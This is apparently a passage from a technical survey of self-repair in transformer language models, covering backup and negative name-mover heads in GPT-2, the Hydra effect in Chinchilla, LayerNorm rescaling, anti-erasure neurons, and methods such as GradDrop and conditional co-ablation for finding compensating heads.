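$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_{i \in D} (y_i - x_i)},$$

where $D$ is the set of heads downstream of the name movers. The shares of the two negative heads add up to 39%. The text says that this follows the ablation of all three name movers, but the caption to the plotted data mentions only those in layer 9, which would be two of the three.

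The other 61% is a net figure. Heads whose contribution fell count against it, so the heads that added support may have added more than 61% in total. The measure also covers only one narrow task.

McDougall and colleagues also found this suppression pattern in the weights of heads in GPT-2 medium, and weaker cases in Pythia, a family of models trained without dropout. This part of self-repair therefore doesn't require dropout, though dropout may still play a role in producing backup heads. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reproduced the IOI circuit in GPT-2 medium and found a negative head that, instead of working against the answer, seemed to lower the score of the wrong name directly.

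Suppressive heads also help explain how a circuit can outperform the model it comes from. Removing both negative heads raised the isolated IOI circuit's logit difference to 4.07, above the whole model's 3.56. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), which applies the same three tests to another task, reports a circuit of 189 heads that scored 0.89 alone, against 0.55 for the intact model. Many of the late heads outside that circuit had been lowering the intact model's score.

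### Adding support or subtracting less

The repair formula counts two different changes equally. Suppose a backup head's contribution to the logit difference rises from 0 to 1, and a negative head's rises from −2 to −1. Each change adds 1, but the backup head now promotes "Mary", while the negative head still suppresses it, only less strongly. If no other head were copying "Mary", weaker suppression could not supply the name.

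When the name movers predict "Mary", negative heads attend to "Mary" more and lower its score, while backup heads attend to it less, which keeps them from copying it. Ablating the name movers reverses both effects. McDougall and colleagues traced this pattern in the weights by calculating how a name mover's output for each of 141 names would change a later head's attention to that name. Ahmad and colleagues instead interpret the backup heads as counterweights already active in the intact model.

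Researchers do not yet know what holds the backup heads back. McDougall and colleagues removed the part of the name movers' output that directly raises the logit of "Mary" from the signal reaching later heads. Most backup heads' contributions hardly changed, so some other part of the output must control them. Even the negative heads respond only partly to the direct prediction of "Mary", so the simplest form of copy suppression does not fully describe them either.

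Neither kind of repair helps much if the fault is earlier in the circuit. Removing the four S-inhibition heads cut the isolated circuit's logit difference to 0.24, even though all its name movers and backups were intact. Wang and colleagues also weakened the signal in the whole model without ablating anything, by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last one, so that both names occurred twice. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the model preferred the wrong name in only 0.4% of cases.

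## Self-repair across whole models, from Chinchilla to Pythia

Researchers found the backup heads on one narrow task in GPT-2 small, which OpenAI had trained with dropout. Two later studies looked for similar behaviour more widely. McGrath and colleagues removed whole attention layers from a 7-billion-parameter model in 2023, and Rushing and Nanda removed single heads from several families of models in 2024. In both studies, changes later in the network made up for part of the loss.

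### Removing attention layers from Chinchilla

McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied a 32-layer model from the company's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one that names the baseball player Honus Wagner and continues "professionally plays the sport of". They tracked the logit of the model's own top prediction relative to the average logit over the vocabulary.

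For each layer, they compared the direct effect with the total effect. They calculated the direct effect by multiplying the layer's output by the unembedding matrix, keeping the final rescaling fixed at its value in the intact model. They measured the total effect with resample ablation, averaging over 15 replacements because single ones gave noisy results.

For most prompts and layers, the team found that the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because ablation removes the layer's own contribution and can also damage later layers that depend on it. The two measures were also poorly correlated outside the late layers.

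To find out where the difference came from, they measured every layer's direct effect before and after each ablation. In one example, when they removed attention layer 18, the contribution of attention layer 20 grew, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. The ablations usually still left the model weaker.

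In the intact model, several late MLP layers lowered the logit of the leading token, cancelling part of what the attention layers had added. The team called this "erasure". Removing an important attention layer also changed the behavior of these MLP layers, which then lowered the logit less.

A toy model shows why ablation alone cannot tell erasure from a backup. Let a component's output $x$ normally equal some signal $u$, and let the final output be $y = x + f$, where $f$ is a later component's response. The two cases are

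$$f_{\text{erasure}} = -x, \qquad f_{\text{backup}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Setting $x$ to zero leaves $y$ unchanged under both erasure and backup. The signal never reaches the output under erasure, where $y$ is always 0, but always reaches it with a backup, where $y$ is always $u$.

### How much the later layers restored

The team then ablated every layer on every prompt and added up the changes in the direct effects of all later layers. These changes were strongest in the middle of the network, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. Removing a layer that had added 2 to the leading token's logit would therefore lower that logit by about 0.6. At every layer beyond layer 13, repair was incomplete on average.

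The response was most predictable at layer 23, where the size of the layer's direct effect accounted for 92% of the variation in compensation between prompts. This does not mean that 92% of the loss was restored. Almost all of the compensation for ablating that layer came from MLP layers that erased less. No new head took over, so the name "Hydra effect" fits this case rather badly. Later attention layers contributed more when the ablated layer was earlier in the network.

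Removing whole layers cannot show which heads compensate. The measurements also covered only direct support for the leading token. McGrath and colleagues note that layer 20 might also have replaced information that other layers needed, but they did not test this.

### Repair without dropout

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout produced the backup heads in GPT-2 small. DeepMind trained its Chinchilla model without dropout or any technique that skips whole layers, and the model still showed self-repair. This shows only that dropout isn't necessary for self-repair, although McGrath and colleagues wrote that it disproved the dropout explanation.

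The result matters because developers have largely stopped using dropout to train large models. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, note that OpenAI trained GPT-2 with a dropout rate of 10%, while the developers of recent open models such as LLaMA report using no dropout. If dropout were the only cause of self-repair, the effect would occur mainly in older models and have little relevance to how current chat models refuse requests.

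Liu, Bauer and Manning also found a hint that dropout adds redundancy. They trained BERT models with and without it and tried to change facts the models had learned. One editing method, which uses gradients to alter the weights, succeeded more often on the model trained without dropout. They suggest that dropout leaves several independent copies of a fact, so an edit can miss some. But they did not look for the copies, and a second editing method worked about equally well on both models.

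It is puzzling that a model trained without dropout tolerates a kind of damage that never occurs in use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself sometimes breaks a component, so networks that can compensate for the loss do better. They call this "natural dropout" and present no evidence for it.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda asked whether repair also happens after a much smaller ablation, on text that nobody had chosen for the purpose. They tested Pythia models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters, along with GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium and Llama-7B. For the Pythia and GPT-2 models, they used a million tokens from the Pile, the collection of text on which Pythia was trained. They resample-ablated one head at a time and recorded the change in the logit of the correct next token. They define self-repair as

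$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the actual change in that logit and $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Take again a head that adds 0.5 to the correct logit, with a replacement that adds nothing, so that $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}} = -0.5$. The equation then covers several outcomes:

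| Change in the logit | Self-repair | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | No net repair |
| −0.2 | 0.3 | Later changes offset 60% of the loss |
| +0.1 | 0.6 | Later changes overshot, and the prediction improved |
| −0.7 | −0.2 | Later components did worse without the head |

Most heads have a sizeable direct effect on only a few tokens, so Rushing and Nanda averaged each head's self-repair over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers of every model showed some self-repair, but it was usually partial, and removing the head still lowered the logit a little.

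Repair varied widely around these averages. For the same head, it could be almost absent on one token and exceed the damage on another. Some heads had large direct effects that were not clearly related to the damage from removing them. Rushing and Nanda reject any simple rule, such as one that late heads are always repaired by 70%, and doubt that self-repair has a single explanation. The 70% from Chinchilla is best read as an average for the middle layers of one model on one kind of prompt.

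They expect ablation to still reveal a circuit's main heads when repair is partial, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest. Ablation is more likely to miss borderline heads, and heads for narrow tasks on which repair is complete.

### Repair by rescaling

Rushing and Nanda had expected later heads and MLP layers to do nearly all the repairing. Some of it turned out to come from LayerNorm, the step that divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Take a head in the last layer with nothing after it except the final LayerNorm. If $S$ is the divisor in the intact model and $S'$ the divisor after ablation, the new logit is

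$$\text{logit}' = \frac{S}{S'}\left(\text{logit} + \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}\right),$$

and subtracting the original logit gives

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}.$$

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head makes $S/S'$ equal to 1.02. The new logit is 1.02 × 14.5 = 14.79. It falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, so the self-repair is 0.29, even though no other component changes its output.

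The divisor shrinks because components often write in similar directions, especially when several predict the same token, so removing one shortens their sum. When one head in Pythia-160M was ablated, the divisor shrank 91% of the time with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and always with zero ablation, measured on the tokens where the head had the largest direct effect. Zeroing another head in that model sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though only LayerNorm came after that head.

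Rescaling is a weak kind of repair, because it multiplies all the logits by the same factor and cannot change which token has the highest logit. Suppose a rival token in the example above has a logit of 14, to which the head contributes nothing. Removing the head cuts the logit difference between the correct token and its rival from 1 to 0.5, and rescaling brings it back only to 0.51. Rescaling therefore repairs more than half of the loss in the correct token's logit but almost none of the loss in the logit difference.

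Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. Elsewhere in the paper they describe this figure as a share of the repair, which is a different quantity. If later changes offset half of a head's effect and LayerNorm alone offsets 30%, LayerNorm accounts for 60% of the repair. To get a usable average, they had to cap each token's percentage between 0 and 100. They also used tokens on which rescaling should be unusually strong. They say the number should be treated as a sign that the mechanism exists, not as a precise measurement. In 2026, Ahmad and colleagues attributed at most 4.5% of the compensation they audited to LayerNorm, and Gong and colleagues found that freezing LayerNorm made backup heads easier to identify.

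Whether rescaling counts as repair depends on how one defines a direct effect. Rushing and Nanda hold the divisor fixed, whereas Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, let the final divisor change and count the result as part of the head's own effect. By their definition, the head in the example has a direct effect of 0.21 and there is no self-repair. Across all heads in GPT-2 small, the two calculations differed by 49% of the average effect. The team also fine-tuned GPT-2 models to work without LayerNorm, which made them only slightly less accurate at predicting text, and in GPT-2 small the discrepancy disappeared. Removing heads from such a model would show how much repair remains when rescaling cannot contribute.

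### Neurons that suppress less

The other mechanism Rushing and Nanda describe is "anti-erasure", in which a later component normally cancels a head's output but stops doing so when the head is removed. McGrath and colleagues had seen this in whole MLP layers, and Rushing and Nanda traced it to single neurons.

In one experiment, researchers removed a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M and, on each token, picked the neuron in that layer whose contribution to the correct logit rose most. In most cases, the neuron had been lowering that logit before the removal and lowered it less afterward. The layer as a whole nearly always raised the logit, so measuring only the whole layer would have hidden the suppression. This resembles copy suppression in attention heads, where removing the name mover heads also left less to suppress.

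A handful of neurons can account for a large part of the repair. In over 40% of cases, a single one of the 11,008 neurons in Llama-7B's last MLP layer offset at least a tenth of the removed head's direct effect. Different neurons did this on different prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that contributed most to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens with the most repair.

The concentration results partly from choosing the top neurons separately for each token, based on how they responded. Rushing and Nanda also estimate that about 40% of the layer's neurons changed by small amounts that mostly cancelled one another. The top neurons' contributions can therefore add up to more than the total repair, with many other neurons offsetting the excess.

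More recent work shows that later layers routinely cancel part of what earlier ones write, even in undamaged models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the outputs of adjacent layers on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Mistral, each layer's output tended to point partly in the opposite direction to the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 would be exactly opposite). MLP layers did most of the cancelling. The pattern was missing early in pretraining and appeared as training went on.

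When Patrawala and colleagues doubled a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they deleted the output from the next layer's input, the next layer often wrote in the same direction as the missing output, especially early in the network. This looks more like replacement, since anti-erasure alone would only have stopped the opposition. They caution that deleting a layer's whole output puts the model in a state that normal text never produces.

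Self-repair in general cannot depend on this layer-by-layer cancelling. GPT-2, the family in which backup heads were discovered, did not show it. The cancelling was also strongest in the first two-thirds of the network, whereas the erasure in Chinchilla happened in late layers.

### The iterative inference hypothesis

Rushing and Nanda explain why self-repair exists using the iterative inference hypothesis, an older idea about networks whose layers add to a running sum. According to this hypothesis, the residual stream holds a draft of the final prediction, and each layer adjusts it to reduce its error. Many heads could then perform the same task. For example, an early component signals that a name should be copied, the first head able to copy it does so, and its output signals to later heads that the copying is done. If that first head is missing, the original signal remains and a later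 head copies the name, without any part of the network having to detect the damage.

Several observations fit this account. Models build up their predictions gradually and can still be fairly accurate without their last layer. The backup heads in GPT-2 small sometimes copy names on ordinary text, so they have a function besides backup. They also begin copying names in the name-completion task when given the residual stream that the name movers normally receive. This last test is less independent than it seems, because it amounts to zeroing every layer between the two groups of heads.

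A more direct test fed a head's output back into its own input. If that output signals that a task is finished, the head should then contribute less. Some heads did, including one in GPT-2 medium whose contribution fell as the experimenters added more of its output. Other heads contributed more, and some showed a mixture of both responses, so the signal cannot be universal.

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) offers indirect support. It looked for signs that models solve mathematical problems by building each step on the results of earlier layers, and found none. Later layers also had little effect on predictions at future positions. Layers that mainly refine the current prediction would behave this way.

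There is also evidence against the hypothesis. Rushing and Nanda's informal impression was that previous-token heads and induction heads are not repaired. The S-inhibition heads in the name-completion circuit also fit the hypothesis poorly because they work only as one stage in a fixed sequence, and later heads cannot easily redo a step whose result was needed several layers earlier. The hypothesis may therefore apply to simple tasks near the output, such as copying a name, but not to the intermediate steps that prepare for them.

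Self-repair should not be counted as independent evidence that layers refine a shared draft. Rushing and Nanda used that hypothesis to explain self-repair, so it needs to predict something else too. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of transformers that make predictions from tables of data, nevertheless cites self-repair as support. Rushing and Nanda call their evidence preliminary and say that many cases of repair may be side effects of pushing a model into states that no input could produce. One such case is rescaling by LayerNorm, which would happen whether or not layers refine a draft.

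### Recovering from a damaged input

Language models can also give the right answer when part of the prompt is missing or misspelled. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, studied this in small transformers without MLP layers. They trained the models to continue undamaged number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, then replaced some numbers with zeros and tested whether the models still predicted the next number correctly. A 10-layer model was right 94.9% of the time with 10% of the numbers zeroed, and 22.6% of the time with 50% zeroed.

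To test whether particular heads were responsible, they disabled four, six or all eight heads in one layer at a time. Averaged over the ten layers, accuracy stayed within four percentage points of its original level in every condition. With all eight heads disabled, it was 95.3% at the lightest damage and 22.5% at the heaviest. Garg and Beck conclude that recovery draws on information accumulated in the residual stream and doesn't depend on the heads of any single layer.

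The experiment doesn't show how much redundancy there was between layers, because the other nine layers were always intact. The ablation was also fairly mild. Each disabled head attended equally to every position so far, so it could no longer select among them but still passed on their average. Averaging the results over ten layers could also hide one layer that mattered more. At the lightest level of damage, though, no layer can have been indispensable, because a single complete failure would have limited the average result to 90%.

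Garg and Beck traced how the damage spread in the small model and in five pretrained models with 1 to 32 billion parameters by restoring the undamaged activations at chosen positions. They did not repeat the head ablations in the pretrained models. In both the small and pretrained models, restoring the damaged positions had the largest effect in early layers, and restoring other positions mattered more in later layers. In the small model, the effect finally concentrated at the position where the model makes its prediction.

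Garg and Beck point out that repairing an input is a different problem from repairing a lost component. When a number is missing from a sequence, every head still works, and the model can infer the rule from the remaining numbers. This is close to what it does on any text, where the evidence is also incomplete. When a head is missing, the input is complete, but some other component must supply the lost output or make it unnecessary. A network with no spare heads could still recover from a damaged input if the rest of the input contained enough information.

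Training can also improve a model's tolerance of damaged input and its tolerance of missing heads separately. After fine-tuning on sequences with half of their numbers zeroed, the 10-layer model was still right half the time with 90% of the numbers damaged, up from 40%. That training rewarded the model for handling missing numbers, not missing heads. Similarly, a chat model that still refuses a harmful request full of spelling mistakes may have no backup for the heads that produce the refusal.

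## Finding backup heads that single ablations miss

Suppose two attention heads, A and B, can each supply a logit difference of 2, and having both adds nothing more. Let $a$ and $b$ be 1 while a head works and 0 once it is ablated. The logit difference is then

$$L = 2(a + b - ab).$$

Ablating A leaves $L$ at 2, and so does ablating B, so each head appears to have no effect. Ablating both lowers $L$ to 0, a joint effect of 2. The interaction term is the joint effect minus the two single effects:

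$$I_{AB} = \Delta_{AB} - \Delta_A - \Delta_B = 2 - 0 - 0 = 2,$$

where $\Delta$ is the drop in $L$. The whole behaviour depends on these heads, but all of it lies in the interaction, which tests of one head at a time cannot measure.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes circuits as combinations of OR, AND and ADDER gates. The two heads above form an OR gate. In an AND gate, the signal needs both heads, and in an ADDER gate, each head contributes part of the signal.

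One can test such a gate by corrupting a clean run, which is resample ablation with a prompt that has a different answer, or by the reverse experiment of restoring a head's clean output in a corrupted run. With a logit difference of 2 in every intact gate, the results are:

| Gate | Logit difference | Drop from corrupting A | Drop from corrupting both | Interaction | Gain from restoring A alone |
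|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | $2(a+b-ab)$ | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| AND | $2ab$ | 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| ADDER | $a+b$ | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Corruption misses the OR gate, as in the example above, and restoration misses the AND gate, where the second input is still corrupted.

Most methods for finding circuits corrupt clean runs, and their results for an OR gate of heads A and B depend on the search method. If a greedy search tests A first, the output doesn't change, so the search deletes A permanently. It then keeps B, which is now the only source of the signal. Testing B first would have kept A instead. A search that trains gates under a size penalty also keeps only one head, because the second adds nothing, and which one it keeps depends on the starting values of the trained gates. A gradient score finds neither head. Chen and colleagues confirmed all three outcomes in a one-layer transformer with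 two heads.

To fix this, they run both tests and combine the results. A connection that matters only under corruption belongs to an AND gate, one that matters only under restoration belongs to an OR gate, and one that matters under both belongs to an ADDER. This works only if the two searches return circuits of about the same size. Otherwise the more lenient search picks up extra ADDER connections, which then look like AND or OR connections.

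Chen and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small with three tasks, including name completion. Removing a combined circuit did more damage than removing a corruption-only circuit of the same size, so the combined search had missed less. The combined circuits also varied less between repeated searches. For name-completion circuits of 1,000 connections found by training gates, two corruption-only circuits differed by about 90 more connections on average than two combined ones. But except with the gradient method, the combined circuits reproduced the model's behaviour no better than the corruption-only ones, and the team concedes that this makes the combined circuits' advantage hard to demonstrate.

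In the name-completion circuit, the OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function. For example, several induction heads fed one S-inhibition head, and several S-inhibition heads fed one backup name mover. AND gates joined heads with different functions. The three name movers reached the output through an ADDER gate. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that removing the first two from the isolated circuit caused nearly equal losses.

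ADDER gates had the largest effect on the output, which supports Mueller's view that causes in neural networks usually combine additively. It is harder to say how common OR gates are, because the proportions depend partly on the search method. The greedy search found nearly equal numbers of all three kinds of connection, while the gate-training search found mostly ADDER connections.

Restoration is also less useful for backup heads than for parallel ones, because a backup head's output in the clean run contributes little. Gong and colleagues measured how much GPT-2 small's eight documented backup heads contribute directly to the logit difference. This contribution was 0.57 in the intact model and 1.68 with the name movers removed, so restoring the backups' clean outputs would supply only about a third of what they can contribute.

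### Gradient scores that allow for repair

Attribution patching, a relative of the gradient score that Michel and colleagues used for pruning, estimates the effect of corrupting component $n$ as

$$\hat{I}(n) = (n_{\text{corrupt}} - n_{\text{clean}})^{\top}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n},$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the measure of behaviour. It takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

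Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) explain in *AtP* that self-repair makes this estimate unreliable. Under self-repair, a component's indirect effect, which passes through later components, has the opposite sign to its direct effect. If the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.8, the total is 0.2. But if the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by a quarter, the estimated total is 0 and the component disappears from the ranking.

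Their correction, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's $N$ layers, each time blocking the gradient through one layer. It then averages the sizes of the estimates:

$$\hat{c}(n) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{N}\bigl|\hat{I}_{\ell}(n)\bigr|\right].$$

When the blocked layer is the one that compensates for a component, the cancellation stops and the component's effect becomes detectable. In Pythia-12B, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of three important neurons that the plain method had missed. Two of them had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, a sign of heavy cancellation. GradDrop helped less when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tended to be specific to a prompt.

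A different kind of repair happens inside a single head. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, give an example in which a head puts half of its attention on each of two positions that hold the same value, 1, and none on a third position that holds 0. Its output is 1. Suppressing either of the first two positions leaves the output at 1, because the softmax moves the attention to the other. If $s_j$ is the attention weight on position $j$ and $g_j$ is the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, the gradient with respect to the attention score is

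$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j\sum_{k\neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k).$$

It vanishes when all the positions that receive attention have the same $g$, even though suppressing them together would change the answer.

To counter this, Edin and colleagues flatten the attention weights by recomputing the softmax at a temperature of 2, but only during the backward pass. Weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 become about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09, so the third position, which holds a different value, counts for more and the gradient doesn't vanish. They also hold the LayerNorm divisor fixed and halve the gradient wherever the network multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. On a public benchmark for finding circuits, the method averaged 2.13 on one faithfulness score, against 1.56 for the next best method with results on every task, but it only matched that method on a second score. It assumes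 that any change to the model would disturb all the interchangeable attention scores together, which the team admits is naive.

Neither GradDrop nor flattening the attention weights can reveal a fully dormant backup. In the two-head example, the gradient with respect to A is $2(1-b)$, which is 0 as long as B works. GradDrop blocks gradients but leaves B working, and flattening the attention weights corrects only for duplicate positions within a single head.

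### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues instead score each head by how much its effect grows after the heads already known to matter are ablated. In the two-head example, suppose B is the known head. Ablating A has no effect in the intact model but an effect of 2 once B is ablated, so A's score is 2.

Adding a third head, C, to the same example shows the idea behind their proof that scores from the intact model can fail. No later component uses C's output. In the intact model, A and C can have the same output, both have a gradient of 0, and ablating either changes nothing. Any score calculated from those three quantities must therefore be the same for A, the backup, and C, the irrelevant head. But once B is removed, ablating A worsens performance by 2, while ablating C still has no effect.

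The actual score uses the logits of the whole vocabulary. Let $S$ be the set of known heads, $u$ a candidate, $z$ the intact model's logits and $z_M$ the logits after ablation of a set $M$. The score is

$$\text{score}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}\bigl(z_S - z_{S\cup\{u\}}\bigr) - \mathcal{E}\bigl(z - z_{\{u\}}\bigr),$$

which is the size of the candidate's effect with $S$ removed minus its size in the intact model. The size of a change $v$ in the logits is

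$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar{v})^2\right], \qquad \bar{v} = \sum_i p_i v_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the intact model's probability for token $i$. This is the variance of the change across the vocabulary, with likely tokens counting for more. Adding the same amount to every logit gives a variance of 0, as it should, because the softmax ignores such a shift. The score does not need to know the right answer.

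Subtracting the intact effect matters because a head that is important in both conditions is not a backup. An ADDER head whose contribution stays the same scores 0.

### What the growth contains

The growth in a candidate's effect can be written exactly in terms of interactions. For a set of more than two heads, the interaction is the joint effect minus the interactions of all its smaller subsets, where a single head's "interaction" is just its own effect. The joint effect of a set is therefore the sum of the interactions of all its non-empty subsets. Now subtract the joint effect of $S$ from that of $S$ plus $u$. Every term that doesn't involve $u$ cancels, leaving $u$'s own effect and its interactions with members of $S$:

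$$\delta_{u\mid S} - \delta_u = \sum_{\emptyset \neq R \subseteq S} I_{R\cup\{u\}},$$

where $\delta_u$ is the change in logits from ablating $u$ in the intact model and $\delta_{u\mid S}$ the change from ablating it after $S$.

With three name movers in $S$, the sum has seven terms: three pairs, three triples and one set of four. The larger sets can matter. If any one of three interchangeable heads is enough, ablating two of them has no effect, so every pairwise interaction is 0 and the whole effect appears in the triple. Ablating the third head has an effect only when both of the others are already ablated.

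Conditional co-ablation measures the sum without calculating each term. But the terms can cancel, so a head that shows no growth may still interact with the known heads. The larger sets added little in GPT-2 small, where a version of the score limited to pairs found the backups nearly as well, although it needed 567 forward passes instead of 283.

### Recovering the GPT-2 backups

Gong and colleagues tested the method on the name-completion circuit, where Wang and colleagues had already labelled eight backup name movers. They supplied the three name movers as the known set and ranked the other 141 heads, using 96 prompts and zero ablation. They scored each ranking by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head that is not one. Chance is 0.5. The averages over four samples of prompts were:

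| Score | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Single ablation, intact model | 0.603 |
| GradDrop, intact model | 0.665 |
| Size of effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in GradDrop score after removing the name movers | 0.938 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

The gap between 0.665 and 0.941 overstates co-ablation's advantage over gradients, because co-ablation used knowledge of which heads were the name movers and the intact-model baseline did not. GradDrop, which used the same knowledge and the same before-and-after comparison, did practically as well. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the before-and-after comparison, and the choice of importance measure matters less.

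Ranking heads in the intact model by how closely the size of their output tracked that of the name movers also did well, scoring 0.93. This does not contradict the proof, which concerns scores computed for each head separately and backups that are fully dormant. The ranking compares heads with the name movers, and the real backups are somewhat active in the intact model.

An ROC-AUC of 0.941 is less impressive when only 8 of 141 heads are backups. The top eight heads in the co-ablation ranking included four of the eight documented backups, and the top twenty included six. GradDrop's top eight on the intact model included none. Ranking by the ratio of the two effects instead of their difference put all eight backups in the top twenty, but the team kept the difference because it decomposes exactly into interactions and avoids dividing by numbers close to zero.

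Removing any three heads disturbs the model, so the ranking might have reflected general damage. To check, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in effect on the task, effect on the whole output distribution and depth in the network. Using these sets in place of the name movers gave an average ROC-AUC of 0.40 on new prompts, which is below chance. Using the S-inhibition heads instead gave 0.69. The backups were still easy to find with the LayerNorm divisor frozen (ROC-AUC 0.983), so rescaling did not produce the result.

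The method cannot find the known set of heads itself, but the set need not be complete. One name mover was enough to reach a score of 0.94. Adding four unrelated heads to the set did more harm, lowering the score to 0.74. Scoring takes two forward passes per candidate plus two shared passes, and no backward pass. On one GPU with 48 prompts, it took about six seconds for GPT-2 small and six minutes for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B.

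### How much of the repair these heads carry

In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues measured a logit difference of 2.57 with all heads intact. Removing the three name movers reduced it by 0.28, removing the eight backups reduced it by 0.30, and removing all eleven reduced it by 1.30. The interaction between the two groups is therefore 0.72. In the two-head example, the interaction would have been the whole effect. About half of the logit difference remained after all eleven heads were removed, so the documented heads are far from the only ones that support the answer.

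To test whether the heads found by co-ablation cause the repair, the team ablated the name movers and froze the eight top-ranked heads at their outputs from the intact model, so they could not respond to the damage. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90. Freezing the documented backups instead lowered it by 0.57, and freezing random heads lowered it by 0.27, though the result for random heads varied widely.

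This test confirms that the heads' responses matter, but it cannot single out backups. Freezing GradDrop's top eight heads, none of them a documented backup, produced a loss of 1.36. This is probably because the test also counts weaker suppression as repair, since a negative head frozen at its old output keeps suppressing "Mary" at full strength. A ranking by change in direct contribution repeatedly picked one of the negative name movers, and freezing its top heads produced a loss of 1.62.

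The direct contributions support the same conclusion. Removing the name movers raised the backups' combined contribution by 1.11. It raised that of the other 133 heads, which include the negative name movers, by 1.16, from −0.77 to 0.39. The documented backups thus provided slightly less than half of the total increase, and the rest could easily include the effect of the reduced suppression that McDougall and colleagues had measured.

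Gong and colleagues also tested whether the method could fill in an incomplete circuit. They removed the name movers from both the whole model and the circuit, and defined incompleteness as the difference between the two resulting losses. Incompleteness was 0.47 for a circuit without the backups and fell to 0.24 when they added co-ablation's top eight heads. Adding random heads instead gave 0.50, and the documented circuit scored 0.30. This test is much narrower than Wang and colleagues' completeness test because it checks the removal of only one group of heads.

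Low incompleteness does not prove that the added heads are the right ones. Choosing heads by the size of their effect after the name movers' removal, without subtracting their effect in the intact model, lowered incompleteness further, to 0.18. Yet only one of the top eight heads chosen this way was a documented backup. A stricter check removed the name movers and eight chosen heads, then compared the logit difference on each prompt with the logit difference when the documented backups were removed instead of the chosen heads. The average gap was 0.99 for co-ablation, 1.24 for random heads and 1.71 for heads chosen without the subtraction. Co-ablation's gap was the smallest, but it is still large, since removing the documented set lowers the logit difference by only 1.30 in total.

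### Beyond the documented backups

Other circuits have no list of backups to check against, so Gong and colleagues measured repair directly. After ablating a known set of heads, they froze one candidate head at a time at the output it had before the ablation and recorded how much further performance fell. They did this for name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate-token heads, using three forms of prompt for each, and compared the results with co-ablation scores from separate prompts.

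The rank correlation between a head's score and how much repair it does was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.123, with a 95% interval from 0.047 to 0.201. It was about 0.20 for name movers and 0.03 for duplicate-token heads. The score is therefore too weakly related to repair to predict how much an individual head will do.

The team also tested eight other models, from Pythia-160M to Llama-3.1-8B, on repeated sequences of random tokens. They treated each model's four strongest induction heads as the known set, removed them along with the ten heads ranked highest by co-ablation, and measured how much worse the model predicted the repetition. In every model, predictions worsened more than when the ten additional heads were chosen at random, by a factor of 6.7 on average. The factor was 22 for Qwen2.5-7B, and the average without that model was about 3.6.

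GradDrop on the intact models did equally well, with an average factor of 6.9, so co-ablation's advantage over GradDrop in GPT-2 small did not appear here. But this test counts any damage from removing heads, including heads that already matter in the intact model, so it cannot show which method found more backups.

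## Whether the network reacts to damage

Conditional co-ablation compares a component's effect before and after researchers remove the main heads. This can show that the effect changed, but not how. The component may have been inactive until the damage, or it may have followed the same rule throughout while its input changed. Ahmad and colleagues argue for the second explanation, in which the components that seem to repair a model already counteract the main signal when the model is intact, and ablation only removes what they were counteracting.

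### Ablation as a dose

Take a neuron that responds differently to a true statement and to a false version of it. Let $a$ be its activation on the statement the model is reading and $a'$ its activation on the other version. The midpoint is $m = (a + a')/2$ and the contrast is $\Delta = a' - a$. Setting the neuron to any value $v$ then amounts to a dose

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

Dose 1 leaves the neuron at its normal value. Dose −1 sets it to its value in the other version, and dose 0 sets it halfway between the two, where it favours neither answer.

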